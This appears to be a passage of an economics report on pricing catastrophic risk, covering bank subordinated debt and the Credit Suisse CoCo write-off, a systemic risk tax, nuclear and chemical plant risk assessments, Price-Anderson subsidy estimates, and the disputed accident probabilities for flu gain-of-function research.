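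The economist Charles Calomiris proposed in 1997 that banks issue subordinated debt equal to 2 percent of their assets and pay no more than 50 basis points above the riskless rate on it. In a later version for developing countries, the debt would last two years, with one twenty-fourth maturing each month, and the cap would be about 3 percentage points. A bank that couldn't sell new debt below the cap would have to shrink its assets by about 4 percent over the next month. If investors kept refusing to buy, the bank would disappear in a little over two years. Large banks would have to sell the debt to foreign financial institutions, which the banks' own government is less likely to rescue.

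In May 1999, Federal Reserve staff concluded that a well-designed requirement for banks to issue subordinated debt was workable and would probably impose significant extra discipline. Congress asked for a study of such a requirement later that year. The resulting report by the Federal Reserve and Treasury Department, *The Feasibility and Desirability of Mandatory Subordinated Debt*, was completed in December 2000 and recommended waiting for more evidence. Three quarters of the twenty largest banking companies already had subordinated debt worth at least 2 percent of their risk-weighted assets, so the extra benefit was uncertain.

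The two agencies objected most strongly to fixed caps on the spread. Spreads widen for all banks in a recession, so a fixed cap could force sound banks to shrink when borrowers most need loans. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, trading in bank bonds dried up for reasons unrelated to any particular bank. The U.S. Shadow Regulatory Committee, a group of outside experts, had suggested a cap that would move with the market. A bank would break the rule only if its yield stayed above that of moderately risky corporate bonds for three months. A moving cap answers much of the objection, except when investors avoid the whole banking industry.

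The argument for requiring banks to sell subordinated debt is that risky banks otherwise avoid selling it when investors are nervous. Among the fifty largest American banking companies, the riskier ones were less likely to issue it in 1988–91, when many banks were in trouble, and again in 1996–97. The agencies counted this as market discipline, since high rates presumably kept those banks out. But it also means that voluntary sales provide the fewest new prices for the banks regulators most need to watch.

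### Do spreads track risk, and do banks respond?

Evanoff and Wall (2001), in *Sub-debt yield spreads as bank risk measures*, compared these spreads with the capital ratios that American regulators use to decide when to intervene in a weakening bank. They took each measure at the end of the quarter before examiners issued a new rating and tested how well it predicted that rating. Some capital ratios, including the summary measure that triggers intervention, had almost no predictive power. Spreads did slightly better than the best ratio, capital as a share of assets, but the difference was not statistically significant and the prediction errors were fairly large.

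Examiners' ratings are an imperfect test, because an examiner who is too lenient with a weak bank will also rate it too highly. Still, the result suggests that a spread could add to the existing triggers but isn't accurate enough to replace them. The Federal Reserve and Treasury Department also cite a study of five failed banks whose subordinated debt spreads began to rise sharply about five quarters before failure. But DeYoung and colleagues found that examiners routinely learned important facts about a bank's safety several months before bond prices reflected them.

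There is less evidence that banks change their behavior in response to market prices. Bliss and Flannery used data from 1986 to 1997 on 761 bonds from 107 banking companies to see what managers did after their bonds changed in value. The managers' next actions were as likely to lower the value of the debt as to raise it. Market prices may still deter managers from taking some risks in the first place, which a study of this kind would miss.

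Argentina was the only country the agencies found that had tried requiring banks to issue subordinated debt. Under a 1996 law that took effect in 1998, banks had to issue such debt each year worth 2 percent of their deposits, with a maturity of at least two years. They could borrow privately from highly rated banks, and a later amendment let them hold extra capital and reserves instead. The central bank didn't publish which option each bank chose, and the debt hardly traded, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from it about a bank's risk.

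Safer banks were more likely to comply by issuing the debt, which suggests that investors charged risky banks enough to discourage them from issuing it. Calomiris and Powell (2000), in *Can Emerging Market Bank Regulators Establish Credible Discipline*, also found that when the market's estimate of a bank's default risk rose, it tended to fall back toward normal. They concluded that banks were responding to market pressure by cutting risk or debt. But an unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway, and their main evidence came from deposits rather than from this debt. The experiment ended when Argentina's government froze deposits in December 2001 and then defaulted on its own debt, a crisis far too large for a rule about individual banks to prevent.

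### Do the holders expect to lose?

Investors who expect the government to rescue them have no reason to care how risky a bank is. In 1984 the government rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, and protected all of its creditors. Studies of bonds from 1983 and 1984 found no link between a bank's risk and the spread on its bonds. By the late 1980s, the FDIC was making subordinated creditors bear losses when large banks failed, and the 1991 banking law made rescues harder.

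Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, followed 422 bonds from 83 banks and bank holding companies between 1983 and 1991. Yields were related to the risk of the particular bank, most strongly in the last three years, after the policy had changed. Flannery and Sorescu concluded that investors could tell safe banks from risky ones and had adjusted to what the government was likely to do, but they did not claim that this was enough to control what banks did.

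The change did not last for the biggest banks, or never fully reached them. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, in *The End of Market Discipline?*, studied unsecured bonds that traded in the United States between 1990 and 2012. Spreads rose with risk at most financial firms but not at the largest ones. Outside finance, the relationship did not differ by size. They estimated that the expectation of a rescue saved large institutions about 30 basis points a year in borrowing costs, on average. Under the assumptions in the table's first column, a spread 30 basis points too low understates the annual probability of failure by nearly 0.4 percentage points.

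After the 2008 crisis, many banks issued contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, which turn into shares or lose their value when the bank gets into trouble. In *Why and How to Design a Contingent Convertible Debt Requirement* (2011), Calomiris and Herring argued that a well-designed requirement would push banks to raise new capital while they still could. Credit Suisse had issued CoCos that could only be written off, not converted into shares. When the Swiss government arranged the bank's sale to UBS on March 19, 2023, the financial regulator FINMA ordered 16.5 billion francs of these bonds written down to zero. Shareholders, who normally lose first, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

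More than 3,000 people appealed FINMA's order to write off Credit Suisse bonds, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025). In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked the order, ruling that it had no legal basis. The court found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the event that would have allowed a write-off under the bonds' terms had not happened. It also found part of the government's emergency ordinance unconstitutional.

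The court has not decided whether investors get their money back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court in the first of about 360 proceedings, and the lower court suspended the others a week later. *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (Lindemann, 2026) described the dispute as still before the Supreme Court in March. It is unclear who would pay if the bondholders win. *How Credit Suisse's CoCos could rise from the dead* (Proud, 2025) suggests that UBS could, even though FINMA and the government made the decision.

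The lawsuits don't show that the holders had expected a rescue. They may have accepted that they would lose their money if the bank ran short of capital, but then lost it while the bank still met its capital requirements. In that case, their yields reflected only the chance of the events named in the contract, which was lower than the chance that the bank would need saving. The outcome will also affect later spreads, because investors who expect a court to restore their money will accept a lower yield, much like investors who expect a bailout. If the write-off stands, investors will want extra interest for the risk that a regulator acts unpredictably, so a higher spread won't necessarily mean a weaker bank.

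### A tax on losses in a crisis

A spread treats a bank that would fail alone like one that would fail along with many others. The second does more harm, because healthy banks can take over the customers of a single failed bank but not those of half the industry. Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson proposed a tax on this difference in *Measuring Systemic Risk*. Leaving out a fixed amount that doesn't affect incentives, each bank would pay:

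tax = (αg/c) × P(default) × DES + (e/c) × P(crisis) × SES

- α is the share of the bank's debt that the government guarantees, and g is the cost to society of each dollar the government pays out on it.
- DES, default expected shortfall, is the average amount by which the bank's assets fall short of its debts when it defaults.
- P(crisis) is the chance that the banking system as a whole has too little capital.
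- SES, systemic expected shortfall, is the average amount by which this bank's own capital falls below its target in such a crisis.
- e is the harm to the economy from each dollar of missing capital in a crisis.
- c is what a dollar is worth to the bank's owners outside the bank.

The first half of the tax is close to an actuarially fair premium for the guarantee. The second half is new. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets, shares worth $10 billion and a capital target of 8 percent of assets. In a crisis, the first bank's shares would lose 40 percent of their value, leaving it $2 billion short of the target, and the second's would lose 80 percent, leaving it $6 billion short. If a crisis has a 1 in 50 chance each year, and e and c are both 1, the first bank owes $40 million for the second half of the tax and the second bank owes $120 million.

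To predict these losses, Acharya and his co-authors measured how each firm's shares performed on the market's worst 5 percent of days. They combined that with the firm's leverage, the ratio of its assets to the market value of its shares. In a test on 102 large American financial firms, these two measures, taken from the year to June 2007, explained about 27 percent of the differences in how far the firms' shares fell between July 2007 and the end of 2008. Leverage accounted for most of that 27 percent. The measures are useful for ranking firms, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

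The main criticism is that market prices are calm before a crash. They were unusually steady in 2006 and early 2007, while banks were building up the risks that soon caused some of them to fail. If calm prices suggested that the second bank's shares would lose only 20 percent in a crisis, the bank would seem to have enough capital, and the second half of its tax would be zero. The estimate would jump once the crisis started, and the bank would owe $120 million when it was least able to pay. The tax would therefore encourage banks to take risks in good years and then reduce their capital in a crisis.

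A government could set the total tax from the cost of past crises and use market prices only to divide it among banks. This would keep the ranking, which held up moderately well in 2007, without relying on market prices to estimate how likely a crisis is. The same economists also suggested making banks insure against their own losses in a crisis, with private insurers covering a small part and the government covering the rest at the price the insurers set. Private insurers would have their own money at stake, but they could be just as optimistic as shareholders in a boom.

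### Firms that harm outsiders

Investors in a bank's debt lose money in the same failures that cost the deposit insurer, but investors in a chemical company may lose little or nothing when a leak injures its neighbors. The $100 million firm in the earlier example has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. If an accident would leave nothing for its bondholders, they would want about 10 basis points of extra interest, no matter how far the harm exceeded the firm's assets.

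A regulator could still take the probability from the bond market and multiply it by its own estimate of the harm, much as the systemic risk tax relies on the government to choose e. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm gives the correct charge of $10 million. But the firm's spread also covers ordinary causes of bankruptcy, such as a fall in demand or a bad investment, and those would usually account for far more of it than the 10 basis points for the catastrophe. Misjudging the ordinary part by 5 basis points would change the charge by $5 million. Catastrophe bonds, which some people have proposed for risks from artificial intelligence, avoid this problem because investors lose money only when a specified disaster happens.

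The 10 basis points also depend on the firm having to pay for the harm. If victims can't prove what made them ill, or the law caps their damages at a small sum, the accident poses little risk to bondholders and adds almost nothing to the spread. If a parent company keeps the plant in a separate subsidiary, the parent's borrowing rate may also reflect little more than the possible loss of its investment in the plant.

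## Calculating accident probabilities for reactors and chemical plants

Reactors rarely melt down, but their pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Probabilistic risk assessment combines those rates to calculate the chance of an accident the plant has never had. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used the method widely since the late 1980s, and engineers use similar methods for chemical plants. These methods give regulators a probability when accident records and market prices can't provide one.

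### From a power failure to a radioactive release

Engineers start with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a failure of the power grid. They then draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system could work or fail. To find the chance that a particular system fails, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the parts that could cause it.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so a plant that loses grid power needs its own generators to run the cooling pumps. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, either of which could run the pumps alone. Each has a 1.2 percent chance of not starting and a 0.8 percent chance of stopping too soon, so it fails about 2 percent of the time. If the failures were unrelated, both generators would fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But a flood or a batch of bad fuel could disable both at once.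 If the chance of that is 0.0006, the plant loses both generators about one time in 1,000.

Suppose also that the grid fails once in 20 years. If both generators fail too, suppose the crew has an 80 percent chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. If the fuel melts, the containment, a strong building around the reactor, has a 90 percent chance of keeping the radioactivity in.

| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
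|---|---|---|
| A generator works | 0.05 × 0.999 | 0.04995 |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.8 | 0.00004 |
| The fuel melts and the containment holds | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| The fuel melts and the containment fails | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The last two rows add up to 1 in 100,000, which is the contribution of blackouts to the plant's core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability that the fuel overheats and is severely damaged. A full assessment adds many other sequences. If they contribute another 4 in 100,000, the core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000, and with the same containment the frequency of a large release is 5 in a million.

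Finally, analysts estimate the consequences of each release. They simulate how the wind would carry it, account for how many people live in its path and how fast they could leave, and then add up the illness and the contaminated land.

Most of the blackout risk in this example comes from the 0.0006 probability that one cause disables both generators. That number is the hardest to measure because such failures are rare. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and three reactors melted down.

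### How uncertain the numbers are

The first full assessment of reactor accident probabilities was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Earlier estimates had varied widely. A history published by the American Nuclear Society quotes one official, Hanauer, asking beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them.

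Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound. They couldn't tell whether the core melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its error bands, though they couldn't say by how much. Among other faults, the study had too little data and treated common-cause failures badly. On the other hand, it gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. The group also noted that nobody can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

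Supporters of the Reactor Safety Study disputed the direction of its error but accepted that its error bars were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small.

The NRC told its staff to use the method with caution. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The 1975 study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator error as important risks, and both contributed to the accident, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The year before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the agency's research and rules gave these risks too little attention. The method had helped identify which accidents to worry about, even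 though its absolute numbers were doubtful.

In 1990 the NRC published a more careful assessment of five plants, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150). It traced accidents from core damage through containment and release to overall risk, the product of frequency and consequence. The NRC estimated that the 95th percentile of core damage frequency was 10 to 100 times the 5th percentile, depending on the plant. The ranges for different plants overlapped a great deal, so a regulator setting a charge for each plant would often have been unsure which of two plants should pay more.

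In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plants' risk assessments ignored the used fuel stored in pools, and that the NRC made owners do the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. Industry standards have since made the assessments more consistent, and a 2014 NRC study put the chance of a release from one plant's fuel pool after a severe earthquake at about 1 in 10 million years or lower. But an owner whose charge depended on its own calculation would still pay less with every optimistic assumption, so any charge should probably use the NRC's own risk model of each plant.

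### A price for a reactor's risk

Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC, put the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 5 in 1,000 a year. Divided among the country's roughly 95 reactors, that is about 5 in 100,000 each. The NRC's goal for new designs is that the containment should fail in fewer than a tenth of core damage accidents. If a release would do $100 billion of harm, the yearly charge for one reactor is:

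0.00005 × 0.1 × $100 billion = $500,000

A large reactor produces around 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this is less than a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. But all three inputs are uncertain. A range as wide as the widest in NUREG-1150, centered on 5 in 100,000, would run from 5 in a million to 5 in 10,000. A tenth may also be too low for the chance that containment fails, since two of the three best-known accidents, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, released a great deal of radioactivity. (Chernobyl had no containment of the Western kind.) Damage estimates vary too. Arceneaux and colleagues collected owners' calculations of their costliest accidents, the lowest of which was $6 billion, for one reactor at Nine Mile Point in rural New York. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, used $500 billion.

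| Input changed | Low value and yearly charge | High value and yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 5 in a million: $50,000 | 5 in 10,000: $5 million |
| Chance of a release after core damage | 1 in 10: $500,000 | 2 in 3: $3.3 million |
| Damage from a release | $6 billion: $30,000 | $500 billion: $2.5 million |
| All three | $3,000 | $167 million |

The extremes in the last row are unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. But each input alone can change the charge by a factor of 7 to 100.

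The width of the error band also affects the charge. A regulator that is unsure of the risk should base the charge on the average of its estimates (see the section on taxes). Suppose 5 in 100,000 is the middle estimate and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. If the 5th and 95th percentiles are a factor of 10 apart, the average is 1.3 times the middle estimate and the charge is about $640,000. If they are a factor of 100 apart, the charge is $1.3 million, and at a factor of 1,000 it is $4.5 million. The Lewis finding therefore matters for pricing, because if the true error bands are much wider than the published ones, the right charge is higher even when the middle estimate is correct.

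### What the record of core melts adds

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted between three and five core damage events in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima is counted as one event or three. This gives a rate of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, or 4 to 10 times the calculated American figure.

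Counts of severe reactor accidents vary. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018) counted four at Fukushima, for a total of six since 1979, or about one every seven years. The fourth reactor there had no fuel in its core, though its building exploded. Other counts could include earlier partial melts, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, or leave out Chernobyl because its design was so different from that of Western reactors.

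Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three matters for testing the calculated accident frequency. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are a single piece of evidence about how often such disasters happen. The count shouldn't affect the charge, as long as the total damage is divided among the accidents counted. Fukushima did about $200 billion of damage, and counting it as three accidents of $67 billion each gives the same expected harm.

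The world's 400 or so reactors have added around 6,000 reactor-years since then without another core melt. If the total is now 21,000, a frequency of 5 in 100,000 predicts about one accident and gives a 9 percent chance of three or more. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 28 percent. So the record suggests that the calculated figure is too low for the world as a whole, but it doesn't rule the figure out, especially for American reactors. Plants also made changes after each accident. After Fukushima, for example, the NRC accepted an industry plan to keep extra backup equipment at every site.

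The charges differ by much more than the frequencies do. Two large releases in 21,000 reactor-years, at $200 billion each, work out to a charge of about $19 million per reactor per year, nearly 40 times the charge calculated above.

More years without an accident would narrow this uncertainty very slowly. If the true frequency of core damage were f per reactor-year, the chance that a fleet of new reactors would run for 30,000 reactor-years without core damage would be e^(−30,000f). This chance falls to 5 percent when f is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. So even after such a record, the 95 percent upper bound on the frequency would be 1 in 10,000, twice the frequency used in the price. A fleet of 95 reactors would need more than three centuries to accumulate 30,000 reactor-years.

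Including accidents short of a meltdown provides more data. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) ranked nuclear accidents and incidents by their cost in dollars, which gave it more than three times as many events as studies that relied on the official severity scale. This approach assumes that small accidents indicate how often large ones happen. That may not hold, since BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before its 2005 explosion.

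### Where the calculations already involve dollars

An American company that applies to renew a reactor's license generally has to study severe accident mitigation alternatives, changes that would make a serious accident less likely or less harmful. It uses the plant's risk assessment to put a dollar value on the harm each change would prevent, then compares that value with the cost of the change. The NRC's *Reactor risk reference document*, the draft of NUREG-1150, had already compared the cost of such measures with the reduction in risk.

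Suppose the reactor with $500,000 a year of expected harm applies to run for another 20 years. At a 7 percent discount rate, removing all of that harm would be worth about $5.3 million today. A backup pump that removed a fifth of it would be worth $1.1 million, so a $3 million pump would fail the cost-benefit test. If the true core damage frequency were ten times higher than estimated, the same pump would be worth $10.6 million. Real analyses also include the owner's costs for cleanup and replacement electricity, which raises the benefit.

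These studies put a price on the risk, but companies don't have to pay for the expected harm that remains. When renewing a license, the NRC normally requires a worthwhile change only if it concerns the aging of the plant.

The owners' estimates of their worst accidents come from these applications. Fermi 2, near Detroit, had the largest, with $56.8 billion of damage at a frequency of 7.2 in a million a year, which multiplies to $409,000 a year. The same calculation gives about $27,000 for Indian Point 2, which stood near New York City, because its owner put the frequency of its worst accident at less than 1 in a million. The lowest is $19,000, for Nine Mile Point 1. These figures cover only the most costly type of accident at each reactor, so the full expected harm would be higher.

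Private insurers charge for nuclear risk, but their prices appear to depend little on calculated accident frequencies. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the first layer of liability cover that the Price-Anderson Act requires. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the pool considers a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location matter most, so the premium is higher for a large reactor near a city than for a small one in the country. Underwriters also raise or lower each plant's premium based on how its operating record compares with those of all the others. According to the report, there are too few claims to learn from, so pricing relies mainly on the underwriters' judgment.

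The average premium in 2025 for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If every core melt used up the whole policy, a frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year would make the expected payout $25,000 a year. The premium is higher partly because the policy also covers smaller claims and legal costs. Three Mile Island, where the containment mostly held, cost the insurance pools about $71 million.

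The insurers set aside about three quarters of each premium for claims, and after ten years they refund as much of it as the industry's claims record allows. In July 2018 they refunded about $53 million, or 92 percent of what they had set aside from 2008 premiums. But the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an owner that makes its own plant safer gets only a small share of the benefit. The pool's premiums also stayed the same after Fukushima.

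Owners pay more to insure their own property. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (2014) charged the operator of the South Texas plant $4.8 million for a one-year policy with a $1.5 billion limit. An owner therefore has a lot to lose from a meltdown even if the public's losses far exceed the owner's liability.

### How much is the cap on liability worth?

The Price-Anderson Act limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Economists' estimates of how much this saves each reactor differ greatly.

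Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of how likely the worst accident was to fit a curve giving the chance of losses of every size. They then calculated the subsidy from the part of the curve above the liability limit. It was $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

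Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The Congressional Budget Office used risk assessments instead. It took accident probabilities from NUREG-1150's study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage figures from a federal study of a different plant, and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor.

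| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, for before 1982 | $60 million | Insurance premiums, extended to large losses |
| Dubin and Rothwell, for after 1988 | $22 million | The same |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | about $2 million to $6 million | The same, with the contracts reinterpreted |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | Risk assessments |

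The Congressional Budget Office's subsidy estimate of $600,000 a year doesn't follow from the inputs the office gives. An accident that costs about $500 billion and happens 3 times in 100 million years has an expected cost of $15,000 a year. An expected cost of $600,000 would require a frequency of about 1.2 in a million per year, close to the ceiling of 1 in a million that the office took from the Surry study for its deadliest accidents. The office warned against reading its estimate as precise, and calculated that a subsidy ten times larger would add only about 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

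Premium-based estimates are higher mainly because premiums are much larger than risk assessments imply. Extending these estimates to huge losses depends on how quickly losses are assumed to become rarer as they grow. Suppose premiums imply a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a loss above $160 million, the cap is $7 billion and the worst possible loss is $100 billion. The expected loss above the cap is about $425,000 a year if a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, $5.9 million if it is only about three times as rare, and $36,000 if it is about thirty times as rare. Dubin and Rothwell used the NRC's worst-case probability to limit how much this assumption could vary, but that number has all the problems described above.

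Heyes (2002), writing in *Regulation*, doubted his own estimate. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, and he thought no such person existed. He called this "symmetric ignorance" and said the true subsidy might well be ten times his figure. He also suggested that it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That range is hard to reconcile with the dollar estimates, because even 0.5 cents would be about $40 million a year for a large reactor, which is more than most of them.

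The estimates also depend on what would happen without the cap. The Congressional Budget Office compared the present system with one in which a utility buys full insurance. Rothwell, in a later article quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, compared it with ordinary liability. Under ordinary liability, a company buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt if the damage is larger, so the public might recover less than it does now. He concluded that there had been no direct subsidy. He is right that without the cap a utility would go bankrupt rather than pay for a $100 billion accident, but this means ordinary liability also undercharges for the risk. Heyes answers the related argument that no subsidy exists until the government pays a claim. If somebody else paid his car insurance, he writes, it would help him financially whether or not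 he crashed.

### The same method at a chemical plant

Chemical engineers draw the same trees for tanks and pipes. Suppose workers fill a fuel tank 50 times a year, and the level gauge fails to stop the flow once in 1,000 fillings. If a separate automatic shutoff fails one time in 100 and spilled fuel ignites one time in 10, the tank has a serious fire about once every 20,000 years. If an analyst's estimate of each of these three probabilities were three times as high, the estimated frequency of fires would be 27 times as high, and so would a charge based on it.

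Around 2000, a European project called ASSURANCE asked seven teams to assess the same ammonia storage plant independently. Their frequency estimates for the same accidents differed widely, but they largely agreed on which accidents would be the worst. A charge based on the size of the worst accident would therefore have varied less from team to team than one based on its probability. But a charge based on size would have given the owner no reason to install a second shutoff valve, which makes the accident less likely but no smaller.

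## Pricing risks that have no accident record

Some hazards, unlike reactors, have neither parts whose failure rates engineers can measure nor a useful accident record. Scholars have proposed charges for two such hazards, laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous and the training of advanced AI systems. In both cases, someone has to estimate the probability of catastrophe largely by judgment, so the charge depends on who makes the estimate and whether there is a way to correct it.

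### Two estimates of the same laboratory risk

In 2012, research groups reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu, which often kills the people it infects, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Critics feared that a modified strain would escape, and in 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work.

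Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and tried to calculate the risk. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 percent a year. Models of flu outbreaks put the chance that one infection would spread around the world at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. The result was an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They put the mildest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million, and only the larger number fits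 their figure of 2,000.)

If each death counts as a loss of $1 million, far less than American agencies assume, the charge for one laboratory would be between $2 billion and $1.4 trillion a year.

The virologist Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the experiments, concluded in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. At that rate, and with the same death tolls, the charge would be between about $40 and $42,000 a year. Fouchier thought those death tolls were unrealistically high, so his assumptions would give a lower charge.

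The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 40 million, even though both start from the same accident reports. The table lists the steps that account for the difference, with replies from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's step | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count infections per person with access to a laboratory, then multiply by his staff of ten | 3.4 | People with access vary greatly in how much time they spend there |
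| Count only viruses, which caused none of the reported infections | 4 | Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15 percent |
| Allow for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Allow for vaccinating staff | 2.9 | The accident record already reflects vaccination against many of the pathogens |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The same, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
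| Assume that a vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8 |
| Allow for quarantine, which cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 | Somebody has to notice the infection first |
| Assume that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Nobody can count on this before doing the experiment |

The biggest problem with Fouchier's calculation is that he multiplies these numbers as if the safeguards failed independently. An infection that nobody notices gets past both quarantine and drug treatment, much as one flood can disable both of a reactor's generators. Quarantine and lower shedding would together cut the chance of an outbreak about tenfold, not 10,000-fold, if one infection in ten went unnoticed and the vaccine alone did little to reduce spread. That change alone would raise the top of his range from $42,000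 to $42 million.

Accidents outside the laboratory would bypass all of its safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or, in one case, that it contained only a milder flu virus.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also weakly supported. It rests on four infections with various pathogens, and according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, none of the eleven laboratory infections reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists laboratory-associated outbreaks of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. A careful flu laboratory is probably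 safer than the average that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, but Fouchier's figure isn't believable.

The American government commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. The firm also estimated that an escaped natural flu strain could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. These figures imply a charge of $80 million to $80 billion a year for the whole country, or $4.4 million to $4.4 billion for each of the about 18 projects that the National Institutes of Health had identified as ones that might fall under the pause. The high end is still 1,000 times the low end, but even the low end could exceed the cost of a project.

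### Adding the risk to the price of a grant

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed adding a charge like this to the cost of each grant. Gryphon had put numbers on the risks but described the benefits only in words, so officials could not weigh one against the other. Under the proposal, scientists who review grants would judge benefits as they do now, but the price they saw would include the risk. A $2 million flu project with a $4.4 million charge would compete for money as a $6.4 million project. Reviewers might still choose it, or they might prefer a safer way to study the same virus.

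Farquhar and his co-authors suggest two ways to set the price. The first is to make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove fault, which can be hard to do. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't show that any party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and consumers bore the cost. Laboratories would need outside insurance because many universities cover their own losses and couldn't pay for a pandemic.

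An insurer would estimate the probability, and the risk of losing its own money would discourage it from guessing too low. This incentive is weak for rare disasters. If several insurers compete, the laboratory will buy from the cheapest, which probably underestimated the risk the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to anticipate it and raise their prices. But an insurer that underprices a risk of 1 in 10,000 will usually collect premiums for decades without discovering its mistake.

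There may also be no insurers competing to cover these risks. A global pandemic would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, so the law would have to cap liability. The market would be tiny, since as of 2017 only 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. An insurer might spend more on modeling the risk than it could earn in premiums, so Farquhar and his co-authors suggest that governments could subsidize the modeling.

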